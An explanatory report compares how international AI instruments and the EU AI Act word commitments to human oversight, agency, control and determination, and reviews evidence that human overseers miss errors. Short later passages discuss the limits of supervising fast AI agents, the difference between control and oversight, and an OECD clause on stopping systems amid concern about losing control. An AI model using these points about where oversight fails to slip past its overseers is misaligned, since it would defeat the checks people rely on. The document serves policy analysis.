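# Human oversight, agency, control and determination: how the wording of international AI texts differs and what it changes

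## Which texts and words are compared, and how does a word become a duty?

Since 2019 governments have adopted several international texts on artificial intelligence (AI), and nearly all of them include some promise that people will stay in charge. Some texts use the word "oversight" for this, others use "agency", "control" or "determination", and many describe AI itself, or their approach to it, as "human-centric". The words sound similar, but a government that has promised one kind of human role has not necessarily promised another. For example, a technician who watches a screen with a stop button to hand has a different job from an official who must take every decision personally.

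The comparison covers eight instruments or families of instruments. An instrument here is any adopted text that states commitments on AI, binding or not. The first came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. Its council adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) in May 2019 and revised it in 2023 and 2024. In June 2019 the trade and digital ministers of the G20, the forum of large economies, committed themselves to AI principles drawn from the OECD's. The annex containing these principles (G20, 2019) follows the OECD's clauses closely but, as Cole (2024) notes in *AI Regulation and Governance on a Global Scale*, omits the definitions. The General Conference of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*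 (2022) in November 2021, the year before its publication. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, then opened a treaty for signature in Vilnius.

Unlike the other texts compared here, the EU's AI Act is a regulation, which is directly applicable EU law, rather than a text that diplomats negotiated between sovereign states in the usual way. It belongs in the comparison because Article 14 spells out what "human oversight" consists of, which the intergovernmental texts mostly leave open.

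| Instrument | Who adopted it | Legally binding? | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation (2019, revised 2024) | OECD Council | No | "human agency and oversight" |
| G20 AI Principles (2019) | G20 ministers; leaders welcomed them at Osaka | No | "human determination", "human-centered" |
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | UNESCO General Conference | No | "human oversight and determination" |
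| Council of Europe Framework Convention (2024) | Committee of Ministers | Yes, for states and bodies that ratify, once in force | "individual autonomy", "oversight" |
| EU AI Act (2024) | European Parliament and Council of the EU | Yes | "human oversight" |
| UN General Assembly resolutions on AI (from 2024) | UN member states | No | "human-centric", "human oversight" (resolution of March 2024) |
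| Global Digital Compact (2024) | UN member states, as an annex to the Pact for the Future | No | "human oversight", "human-centric" |
| AI summit declarations, Bletchley (2023) to New Delhi (2026) | Governments that chose to endorse each one | No | "human-centric", "human oversight" (Bletchley) |

### Binding law and soft law

Most of the texts in the table are soft law, meaning agreed commitments that are not legally binding. The OECD's council can adopt both binding and non-binding texts. A Decision binds every member that did not abstain, while a Recommendation is a "political commitment" that adhering governments are expected to do their best to fulfil. The council could in principle have put the same sentence about human oversight into a Decision, which would have made it legally binding. G20 ministers wrote "non-binding" into their statement, and UNESCO recommends that its member states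 apply its text "on a voluntary basis".

The treaty is meant to be legally binding, but by mid-2026 it had not entered into force. It does so about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. Albania became the twenty-first signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page in the Dutch government's Treaty Database lists the same 21 signatories and one ratification. The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but it does not count towards the three member states. So for now, the AI Act is the only instrument in the table that a company could be fined for ignoring.

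Soft-law wording still matters, because a phrase that governments easily accepted in a recommendation can turn up in a treaty five years later. The treaty's negotiators deliberately took their definition of an AI system from the OECD. The explanatory report published alongside the treaty gives harmonised terminology as one of the reasons (Council of Europe, 2024). The two definitions are almost identical, except that outputs "can" influence their surroundings in the OECD text and "may" influence them in the treaty.

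### The terms

Because drafters use the same words for different things, it helps to fix a meaning for each before reading any clause.

- *Human oversight*: people watch an AI system's operation or outputs and have the means to intervene.
- *Human agency*: people can form their own views and act on them when they use AI or when AI affects them. Drafters often pair it with *autonomy*, a person's capacity for self-determination.
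- *Human control*: people have the power to direct, limit or stop a system, which may be a single weapon, a single program or AI as a whole.
- *Human determination*: people must make certain decisions themselves and stay responsible for them.
- *Human-centric* (also human-centred or people-centred): a label for AI that serves human interests and values, which drafters rarely define.
- *Human review*: a person re-examines a particular decision that an AI system made or informed.

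These are working definitions, and the adopted texts do not always follow them. The definition of agency is close to the one in the explanatory report to the Council of Europe's treaty, "capacity to form an opinion and act on it". The definition of oversight fits less well, because the same report counts audits, certification schemes, data protection authorities, public consultations and education programmes as forms of oversight, and none of these need involve a person watching a system run. The report opens with a warning that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, so it can help a reader but does not settle disputes about the treaty's meaning. UNESCO likewise extends human oversight beyond the individual to "inclusive public oversight".

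Qiu and Cheng (2026), two legal scholars at Zhejiang University, instead narrow the term. *Consensus and legitimation in global AI regulations*, their study of 47 normative documents on AI, takes "oversight" to refer mainly to human review of a system's decisions, usually after the event. That reading fits many documents, but it merges two jobs that are better kept apart: monitoring a live system, which requires the ability to stop it, and handling a complaint later, which requires the file and the authority to change the result.

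UNESCO's text shows why the distinction is worth keeping. Under it, a person whose rights are affected by a decision should have the option of making submissions to a "designated staff member" who can review and correct that decision. This is a fairly concrete form of human review, but it appears under transparency and explainability, so a reader who looked only at the section headed "Human oversight and determination" would miss it.

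The Council of Europe's treaty is equally authentic in English and French, and the heading of Article 8 uses "oversight" in English and *contrôle* in French. Neither version is wrong, because *contrôle* covers checking and inspection as well as command, but someone translating the French back into English could easily choose "control".

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and policy writers also have a second vocabulary for human oversight and control, which pictures a decision as a loop running from information to action and back. Qiu and Cheng found a three-way version of this vocabulary in roughly a quarter of their documents.

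With a human *in* the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. A phone keyboard, for example, suggests a word and waits for the writer to tap it. With a human *on* the loop (some writers, including Qiu and Cheng, say *over*), the system acts by itself, but a person watches and can step in. Cruise control holds a car's speed, and the driver can brake at any moment. With a human *out* of the loop, the system acts and nobody can approve or veto the individual act. An airbag works this way because no driver could decide in time.

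The main difference is timing. A person in the loop is involved before the system acts, and a person on the loop is there while it acts. A person outside the loop may still choose beforehand whether to switch the system on, or review afterwards what it did. Qiu and Cheng also describe a principle that people should be able to leave an automated process even where no human is in the loop. This is closer to agency than to oversight because it protects the person affected by the process, who may never see the controls.

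Terms such as "human in the loop" are useful for describing an arrangement, but they create no obligation. None of the OECD's Recommendation, the G20's principles and the Council of Europe's treaty uses them. They can also make a weak arrangement sound stronger than it is, since an employee who clicks "approve" four hundred times a day is in the loop by any definition.

### Five questions to put to a clause

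A noun such as "oversight" creates a duty only in a sentence with a subject and a verb. Five questions show what the rest of the sentence adds.

1. Who must act?
2. How strong is the verb?
3. What must they do?
4. When does the duty apply?
5. Which qualifiers loosen it?

The first question is who the duty-bearer is, meaning the party that a clause obliges to act. Surprisingly often, drafters don't name one. The OECD Recommendation says that "mechanisms should be in place" so that people can override or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. That sentence doesn't say who must provide the mechanisms, although the Recommendation as a whole is addressed to governments and to "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active role in a system's life from design to retirement. The G20 adopted the term "AI actors" without the definition.

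A treaty normally places duties on states, and it affects companies only through what those states then do. The Council of Europe's treaty lets each party choose whether to apply its principles and obligations to private companies that are not acting for a public authority, or to take "other appropriate measures". Norway has declared that it will apply the principles and obligations, and Ukraine that it will take other measures. The EU will apply the principles through the AI Act. The same article on oversight may therefore affect Norwegian and Ukrainian software firms through different legal means.

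The treaty alone uses verbs of several strengths. Its parties "shall ensure" some things and "shall seek to ensure" others. They are "called upon to" enable controlled environments for testing AI, and "encouraged to" strengthen co-operation on preventing harm. Article 15 uses the two strongest forms. Under its first paragraph, each party shall ensure that people have effective procedural safeguards where an AI system significantly affects their human rights. The second paragraph requires an effort rather than a result, because each party shall only *seek* to ensure, "as appropriate for the context", that people know they are dealing with a machine.

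The choice of noun matters when a text states what must be done, and so do the small words around it. OECD governments ask AI actors to implement "mechanisms and safeguards, such as capacity for human agency and oversight". Because of "such as", human oversight is an example of a safeguard, and an organisation could fully comply with the clause by using other kinds.

The fourth question is what triggers the duty. UNESCO gives a good example: "final human determination should apply" where a decision is hard or impossible to reverse, or may be a matter of life and death. But it doesn't name a duty-bearer. The most common qualifier, or phrase that loosens a duty, is some version of "appropriate to the context". This leaves open who judges what is appropriate, and if the duty-bearer does, they can narrow the duty considerably.

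An invented clause shows how the answers interact:

> Hospitals shall ensure human oversight of AI triage systems while in use, where appropriate.

Triage is the sorting of patients by urgency. The hospital bears the duty, and the verb "shall ensure" requires a result. For as long as the system is running, the hospital must have someone who watches it and can intervene. However, "where appropriate" allows the hospital to argue that a particular system doesn't need watching.

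Suppose a hospital runs such a system overnight with nobody watching. Under the clause as written, the hospital is in breach unless it can successfully argue that the words "where appropriate" excuse it. If the noun changes, so that hospitals shall ensure "human control", the hospital is still in breach, and the remedy is much the same, which is to put someone on shift with the power to stop the system. If the verb changes instead, so that hospitals "are encouraged to" ensure human oversight, the hospital is no longer in breach. With "shall seek to ensure", the hospital might comply by proving that it advertised the night post and found no one.

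Some changes of noun have practical effects. If hospitals had to ensure "human determination" of each patient's place in the queue, a clinician would have to decide every case, which would take many more clinician hours. If they had to ensure "human-centric" triage, an inspector would hardly know what to look for. But the choice of noun matters only when the verb requires someone to act. If hospitals are only "encouraged to" ensure human oversight, control or determination, ignoring any of the three has the same consequences.

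Qiu and Cheng's linguistic analysis finds that the nouns "protection" and "prevention" are far more frequent in their documents than the verbs "protect" and "prevent". They argue that turning actions into nouns helps drafters reach agreement on the surface but makes the result harder to enforce. Word counts can't prove the claim about enforcement, but the grammar is suggestive, because a text can call for "oversight" without saying who must oversee.

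A strong verb does not create a duty by itself, either. UNESCO's member states agreed that no process in an AI system's life "shall exceed what is necessary" for a legitimate aim, but they apply that text voluntarily, even though "shall" is treaty language. Even in a treaty, "shall" may require less than it appears to. Article 8 of the Council of Europe convention obliges each party to "adopt or maintain measures" to ensure that adequate oversight requirements are in place. According to the explanatory report, the drafters chose "maintain" so that a government could rely on measures it already had, and administrative measures or non-binding guidance may be enough. A state whose existing measures were adequate could therefore ratify the convention without changing them.

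## What does "human oversight" require where a law spells it out?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, covers only "high-risk" systems, so it does not apply to a chatbot that suggests recipes. Some high-risk systems are AI components of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, and Annex I lists the relevant laws. The rest are used for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, which include analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications.

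The Act splits the work between a *provider*, which develops a system (or has one developed) and puts it on the market under its own name, and a *deployer*, which uses it. If a software firm sells a credit-scoring system to a bank, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The person who oversees the system is probably a loan officer at the bank, who may never have met anyone from the firm.

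### Article 14 step by step

Article 14 first requires a high-risk system to be designed with suitable tools, including screens and controls, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. (The European Commission's *Article 14* page has the current text, consolidated on 27 July 2026.) A system whose decisions people could examine only months later would not meet this requirement. The phrase "shall be designed and developed" does not identify who must do this, but Article 16 makes the provider responsible.

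The aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Under the second paragraph, oversight matters most where such risks "persist" after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. The loan officer is therefore a backstop, and the firm cannot sell an inaccurate score and rely on the bank to correct it.

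Oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider must build measures into the system, where that is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the firm might program the screen so that an officer cannot confirm a rejection without opening the applicant's file, and it might instruct the bank to have a second officer re-read one rejection in ten. The firm could leave all of the oversight to the bank's staff if that were proportionate to the risk.

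The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do. The right-hand column below applies each ability to the invented bank.

| Ability in Article 14 | What it could mean for the loan officer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Knows that the score is unreliable for people who have just moved to the country |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output | Has seen real cases in which the score was badly wrong |
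| Interpret the output correctly | Knows that the score estimates the odds of repayment and doesn't take account of a new job |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Can approve a loan that the system scored as bad |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts safely | Can halt a batch of automatic rejections without losing the applications |

The provider must *enable* a person to do these things, "as appropriate and proportionate". If the loan officer trusts a bad score and turns away a good customer, that alone doesn't put anyone in breach of Article 14. The second ability is odd to legislate for, because a provider can easily display a warning about automation bias but can't ensure that it works.

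A human *on* the loop, who watches and can step in, is usually enough for all of this. Only the fifth paragraph requires approval before action. It covers remote biometric identification, such as a camera network that matches faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. A stadium that scanned its gates for banned fans would need both checkers, but a police force might not, because EU or national law can waive the double check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to someone being detained.

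### The deployer's people

Article 14 would achieve little if the bank assigned oversight to someone untrained. Article 26 therefore places a duty directly on the deployer, and this time the wording names who must act. Deployers "shall assign human oversight" to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them the necessary support. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system's operation. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

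The deployer otherwise keeps its "freedom to organise its own resources and activities". Neither article specifies how many cases one person may oversee or how long each should take. An employee who clicks "approve" on 400 cases in an eight-hour day with no breaks has 72 seconds for each. The text doesn't state that "necessary support" includes enough time, though a regulator could argue that it does.

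### When the duties apply

As of December 2026, none of these duties applies. The original date was 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital rules, as Euronews (2025) reported. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) then set new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment;
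- 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I.

The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to the law firm Cooley. Its recitals attribute the postponement to late technical standards and guidance, and to governments' slowness in setting up national authorities. Under the amended *Article 113*, the Act's chapter on penalties has applied since August 2025, but no oversight duty is in force yet, so penalties cannot yet be imposed for breaching one.

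The delay could last longer for some products. If a provider lawfully sells at least one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A credit-scoring system that first reached private banks in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale without complying with Article 14. AI in machinery moves to a separate regime, under which the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

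The legislators also weakened a related duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to *ensure* that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate, and now they must *take measures to support* the development of that literacy. Article 26 still requires training for overseers, so the bank must train its loan officer, but it has more latitude with other staff.

### Where the phrase came from

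The Act's drafters took the idea from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel the Commission had appointed to advise it. The group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019, set out seven requirements, and the first was "human agency and oversight". Agency concerned users' ability to make their own informed choices. Oversight covered three arrangements: a human in the loop, on the loop and in command. A human in command supervises the system's overall activity, including its wider social and economic effects, and decides whether, when and how to use it.

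Researchers still build on that scheme. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), for example, links the three arrangements to levels of risk. Article 14 uses none of the loop terms, but the fourth ability it lists, to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, clearly resembles human command. That ability is narrower, though, because it lets the loan officer ignore one score, while a person in command in the 2019 sense could ask whether the bank should score people this way at all.

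The word "agency" does not appear in the heading of Article 14, and the article protects the people affected by a system only indirectly. Article 26 requires the bank to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them, but Article 14 does not entitle them to demand that the loan officer reconsider the decision.

### Human intervention under the GDPR

That entitlement comes from an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented or a law authorises them. In the contract and consent cases, the person can obtain "human intervention", express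 their point of view and contest the decision.

In the terms used here, this is human review rather than human oversight. If the bank's software automatically rejects a loan, the review starts only when the applicant asks for it, after the decision, and covers only that rejection. The AI Act would require the bank to arrange oversight while the system was running, whether or not anyone complained. A loan officer watching the system might notice an error that the applicant never learns of and so can't contest under the GDPR. But the officer might be too busy to read the file, while an applicant with a grievance has every reason to press for someone to read it.

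The word "solely" may allow an organisation to take its decisions out of Article 22 altogether by adding a person to the process. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document on how to arrange such intervention, takes "solely" to mean without *meaningful* human intervention. Guidance from the Article 29 Working Party, a former joint body of European data protection authorities, similarly says that a "token gesture" is not enough and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Ben Green quotes this guidance in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021).

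The Commission's 2025 package also proposed changes to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation when the AI amendments took effect, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case.

### Do overseers catch errors?

Article 14 assumes that when a system gets a case wrong, a competent person will notice and correct the error before it does harm. That person must have enough information to see the error, enough independence of mind to doubt the system, and both the power and the will to overrule it. There is now a fair amount of evidence about each of these conditions, and much of it is discouraging.

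The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) concentrates on real-time oversight, in which a person can step in before the output takes effect. It calls oversight "effective" only if the person's involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. This test is stricter than the one in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, under which people must be *able* to oversee a system effectively.

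Automation bias affects experts too. In an experiment that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience. The sample was small, but the radiologists were trained and doing their own job, which is roughly what Article 26 requires.

Explanations can make matters worse. Another experiment asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressant treatments for patients described in short case notes. Clinicians who received incorrect machine recommendations with simple explanations chose significantly less accurately. This is a problem for Article 14, because an explanation is an obvious way to help an overseer interpret an output. The EDPS still recommends explanations and cites other research in which well-designed ones reduced over-reliance, so an explanation's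 quality probably matters more than its presence.

An overseer may understand an AI system perfectly well and still not protect applicants from unfair decisions. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Some saw recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from a system that was not. Participants did not tend to follow the fair recommendations more than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

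Field cases support the same conclusion, but less strongly. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The figure is hard to interpret because officers should agree with a system that is usually right. To judge the oversight, an auditor would need to know how often officers overruled the system when it was wrong.

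Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers had formal authority to change a classification, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or banned changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent out automated welfare debt notices, performance targets rewarded staff for volume, and many staff processed the notices without proper review.

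In a study last revised in October 2022, Green examined the same problem by collecting 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Green then compared what the policies expected of people with research on how people behave when they work with algorithms. People deferred to the algorithm when they shouldn't have, and when they overrode it, they often made the result worse. Training helped only to a limited extent.

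Under Article 14 an overseer must be able to override the system, but an override is only useful if the person is right more often than the system when they disagree. The same power also allows biased decisions, such as a loan officer approving friends and rejecting strangers.

Green concluded that such policies give people false comfort, because they make it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm and then allow vendors and agencies to avoid responsibility for the harm. Green proposed *institutional* oversight instead, which is closer to the audits and public consultations that the Council of Europe's drafters had in mind. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public would then review the case democratically, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

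Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American rules on government AI.

### The case for better design

Many of these failures have ordinary causes. The Polish advisers had too little time and training, and some of their managers told them not to use the one power they had. A defender of Article 14 can reasonably reply that this is evidence only against bad oversight, and that whether oversight works depends on design, training and authority.

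The EDPS largely takes this view. It adopts four conditions from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues: the overseer needs a means of intervening, relevant information, the agency to override the system when appropriate, and "fitting intentions". Article 14 of the AI Act provides for the first two, and Article 26 adds authority. Neither article contains much about intentions. The bank could meet every listed requirement and still give its loan officer a reason to rush reviews by paying a bonus for each file closed.

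Some of the practical measures are promising. Overseers can record their own judgment before they see the system's, which makes it harder to simply copy its answer. Trainers can show them real failures, which reduced automation bias in research cited by the EDPS. In airport X-ray screening, software inserts fictional weapons into the images at unpredictable moments, then tells screeners what they caught and missed. This keeps them alert to a threat they might otherwise see once in a career, and it measures how well they spot it. Article 14 does not require deployers to run such a test.

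In May 2026 the EDPS (2026) followed up with a checklist on human intervention, in which it calls for more formal and robust oversight where the risk to individuals is high. The checklist is addressed to EU institutions, but the law firm DLA Piper recommends it to companies preparing for the AI Act. AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, has a guideline devoted to Article 14.

Competence is harder to supply than a checklist because it can fade. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that people keep the skill needed to oversee a system by practising the task, which the AI now does instead. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much the same problem in industrial control in 1983. In the credit-scoring example, the first loan officers to use the system would have spent years assessing applications by hand. Their successors might never have done so, and a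 training course on the software wouldn't replace that experience.

### Systems too fast or too prolific to watch

Better design also assumes that a person could usefully step in at some point. This is less and less true of AI agents, which carry out long chains of actions by themselves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that speed, complexity and the number of decisions can undermine direct review, and that approval becomes "largely formal" when a reviewer lacks evidence, time, authority or a way to change the outcome. It proposes restricting what an agent can do without further authorisation, so that people can focus on the few actions that could do serious damage.

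One standard way to handle a high volume of decisions is to have people check a sample. The EDPS accepts this as practical but notes that the check comes after the decision has taken effect and does not protect people whose cases fall outside the sample. The problem is much larger when AI produces research, including code and experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known work on how *human* overseers could keep up with output on that scale. Methods exist for using AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, but where a law requires oversight by "natural persons", a person must still understand the result.

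### Oversight or control?

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue that regulators use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably, although the two serve different purposes. They describe control as operational, used before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. They describe oversight as either a review of what has already happened or a policy and governance activity, which detects failures, corrects them or gives people an incentive to avoid future ones. For example, a spending cap on an automated purchasing system is a control, while an audit of last month's purchases is oversight.

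Oversight and control are not always easy to separate. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. A manager could see the inspector as overseeing a separate machine, or as a control inside one larger system. They also recognise "active oversight", in which a person monitors a system live and can step in. This is close to what Article 14 means by human oversight, and it can prevent harm only because it gives the person some control. The stop button in Article 14 is a control under almost any definition, and the article's French heading is *contrôle humain*.

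The distinction is useful because each method fails in different conditions. Active oversight works only if the person understands the system and can react before the damage occurs. Nobody can supervise a car's fuel injection pulse by pulse, so engineers set its limits in advance. Tests can catch some faults in AI-written changes to complex software, but watching the changes go in achieves little, since even the developers often don't understand their effects. Reviewing decisions afterwards works well only where people can reverse the mistake, as a bank can with some fraudulent payments.

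A provider of a very fast agent might therefore do best to limit the agent's permissions beforehand. But these limits alone would probably not satisfy Article 14, because people must still be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The provider would also have to build in points where the agent waits for a person, which would slow the agent down.

Manheim and Homewood don't think every system can be meaningfully supervised. They would require a developer or deployer to argue that its supervision methods are sufficient for the specific risks, and they don't accept the mere presence of a human in the loop as proof. For safety-critical work, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) calls first for limits on where, when and how people use AI for decisions, and only then for a well-implemented human in the loop.

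## What did "human determination" mean, and why did the OECD replace it?

Under Principle 1.2 of the OECD Recommendation, AI actors should respect human rights and democratic values, and paragraph (b) gives one example of a safeguard. When ministers adopted the text in May 2019, the example was "capacity for human determination". On 3 May 2024 they changed it to "capacity for human agency and oversight". The OECD defined neither phrase, although it defined five other terms in the Recommendation, including "AI system" and "stakeholders".

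### The two clauses side by side

The table puts the five questions to the clause that the OECD adopted in 2019 and to its replacement.

| Question | May 2019 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | "AI actors" | "AI actors" |
| How strong is the verb? | "should implement" | "should implement" |
| What must they do? | "mechanisms and safeguards, such as capacity for human determination" | "mechanisms and safeguards, such as capacity for human agency and oversight" |
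| When does the duty apply? | Throughout a system's life | Throughout a system's life, "including to address risks" from unintended uses and misuse |
| Which qualifiers loosen it? | "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of art" | The same words, with "the" added before "art" |

The OECD replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight" but kept most of the clause. Safeguards still have to be only "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art", so a company can always reply that nobody yet knows how to put a person in charge of a system like its own. The OECD also kept the words "such as" before the safeguard, so the new one is still optional.

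The change also left the OECD and the G20 with different wording. G20 ministers had adopted "capacity for human determination" in their own principles, which the OECD's revision did not change. China, India and Russia belong to the G20 but not to the OECD, so they have endorsed only the older phrase. Countries that belong to both, such as Japan and France, have endorsed both phrases.

### A final decision, or someone to answer for it?

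"Determination" can mean resolve, self-government, or an official decision, as when a tribunal makes a determination. An English reader has to guess which one the OECD meant, but the translators into French, the OECD's other official language, had to choose. The OECD's *Recommandation du Conseil sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2019) gives the safeguard as "l'attribution de la capacité de décision finale à l'homme" (giving the capacity for the final decision to a human being). On that reading, a system may sort, score and recommend, but a person makes the final decision.

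The OECD's *Recommandation révisée du Conseil sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2024) instead refers to "la capacité d'intervention et de surveillance humaines" (the capacity for human intervention and monitoring) and no longer mentions the final decision. The change is starker in French than in English because the French text translates "agency" as "intervention", so both nouns now describe somebody who watches a system and steps in.

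The French text is strong evidence, but the plain-language summary of the principles that the OECD also issued in 2019 is some evidence on the other side. The summary, reproduced in the news report *America and its economic allies have announced five “democratic” principles for AI*, gives "enabling human intervention" as its example of a safeguard. A person who can intervene doesn't have to decide anything, so the OECD was already explaining the clause to the public in terms close to those it adopted five years later.

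The phrase may have come from campaigners. In October 2018 a civil society coalition launched The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), whose twelve principles include a "Right to a Human Determination". According to the explanatory memorandum, this right means that people, not machines, are responsible for automated decisions. The coalition conceded that a person cannot make a decision before every automated one, and gave the self-driving car as its example. Where a system fails, the right requires a person to assess the outcome, so after a crash somebody would have to examine what the car did. Human review of this kind is much weaker than giving a person the final decision.

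Supporters of the guidelines took them to the OECD while it was drafting. In November 2018, the American privacy group EPIC reported that its president, Marc Rotenberg, had urged OECD countries to endorse them (EPIC, 2018). By March 2019, the OECD's civil society advisory council had also promoted them, according to EPIC (2019). The OECD's expert group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and the committee responsible approved a draft in mid-March. The timing and the matching wording suggest that the OECD borrowed the term, but this evidence is circumstantial.

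If it did, it borrowed a phrase that can mean either that a person makes the final decision or that people are accountable for what the machine decided, whether or not anyone approved it beforehand.

### The reasons the OECD gave

Shortly before the revision, the OECD (2024) reported to its ministers on how governments had put the Recommendation into practice. Under principle 1.2, the report describes human rights assessments, privacy rules, quality labels, projects to reduce bias and laws to protect democratic values. None of these examples concerns who takes a final decision. The report does cite Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU rule on solely automated decisions, but under transparency, as the source of a "right to explanation". Governments may well have had rules that reserved decisions to people, but after five years the OECD was not grouping them under "human determination".

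Paragraph 42 of the report introduces the new phrase. People can repurpose AI systems for tasks that the designers never intended, or misuse them deliberately, for instance in cyber-attacks, or by mistake. "In light of these risks", the OECD suggests, the principle could call for robust safeguards, "including the capacity for human agency and oversight throughout the AI lifecycle". The adopted clause is softer. It omits "robust" and keeps the old "such as" instead of "including", which would have made agency and oversight part of what AI actors should provide.

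This explains why the OECD wanted agency and oversight, but not why it removed "determination". The drafters could have kept all three nouns, and UNESCO had already put "oversight" and "determination" together in a heading. Paragraph 43 calls for "clarifications and additions" to the principle, which doesn't obviously describe replacing a word. The background note that the OECD publishes with the current text lists the reasons for the revision but doesn't mention the change, and neither does *Evolving with innovation*, the OECD's blog post on the update.

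Outside analysts Giardini and Fritz (2024) compared the old and new versions in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* on the day of adoption. They noted that "human agency and oversight" had replaced "human determination" but gave no reason for the change. They also re-sorted 74 types of national regulatory requirement to match the revised principles, but linked none of the moves to the new phrase.

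Three explanations are plausible, though all are inferences. The first is that the OECD replaced "human determination" because of its concern about misuse. A fraudster who clones a voice to rob pensioners makes the final decision about every call, so a capacity for human determination does not protect the victims. Oversight by somebody else, such as a provider who watches for abuse, might help. That would be a good reason to add oversight, but a weaker one to drop determination, which was meant to address a different danger.

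Generative AI may also have made "determination" look dated. In November 2023 the OECD had revised its definition of an AI system to cover systems that produce "content". Deciding who should have the final say is easy for a loan but much harder when the output is a paragraph or a picture.

The most likely explanation is probably that the OECD wanted its wording to match the EU's. "Human agency and oversight" is the exact name of the first requirement in the 2019 ethics guidelines from which the EU's AI Act took its idea of oversight. The OECD's report cites the proposed Act as a reason for another change to the same principle, adding privacy to its heading (which also lost the words "human-centred values"). The OECD therefore had the European text in mind, and one stated aim of the whole revision was to make different countries' rules work together.

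### A new clause for stopping systems

The 2024 revision also added a clause on human power over AI. Principle 1.4, on robustness, security and safety, now calls for mechanisms to ensure that people can override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour". The 2019 version of the principle asked AI actors to keep records and manage risks, but had no clause about stopping a system. The OECD moved the provisions on records and risks to principle 1.5, on accountability.

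Paragraph 51 of the OECD's report explains the proposal by linking it to discussions of the "potential risk of humans losing control over AI systems". It calls this risk a key topic at the United Kingdom's November 2023 AI Safety Summit. The blog post, however, presents the principles as addressing "tangible AI risks" rather than "hypothetical scenarios". The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the OECD had come to regard loss of control as tangible.

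Ministers qualified the report's wording by adding that the mechanisms should be in place "as appropriate" and that decommissioning should happen "safely". Strictly, the clause doesn't require a person to do any of this. An automatic cut-out that halts a trading program once its losses pass a limit would arguably satisfy it. The background note adds "by human interaction", but the note is not part of what ministers adopted.

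The Public Voice's 2018 guidelines paired human determination with termination. Their "Termination Obligation" presumes that systems must remain within human control and requires an institution to end any system for which that is no longer possible. The OECD's 2019 text referred to human determination but had no termination clause. In 2024 the OECD added one and removed the reference to human determination.

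### What UNESCO put under the same word

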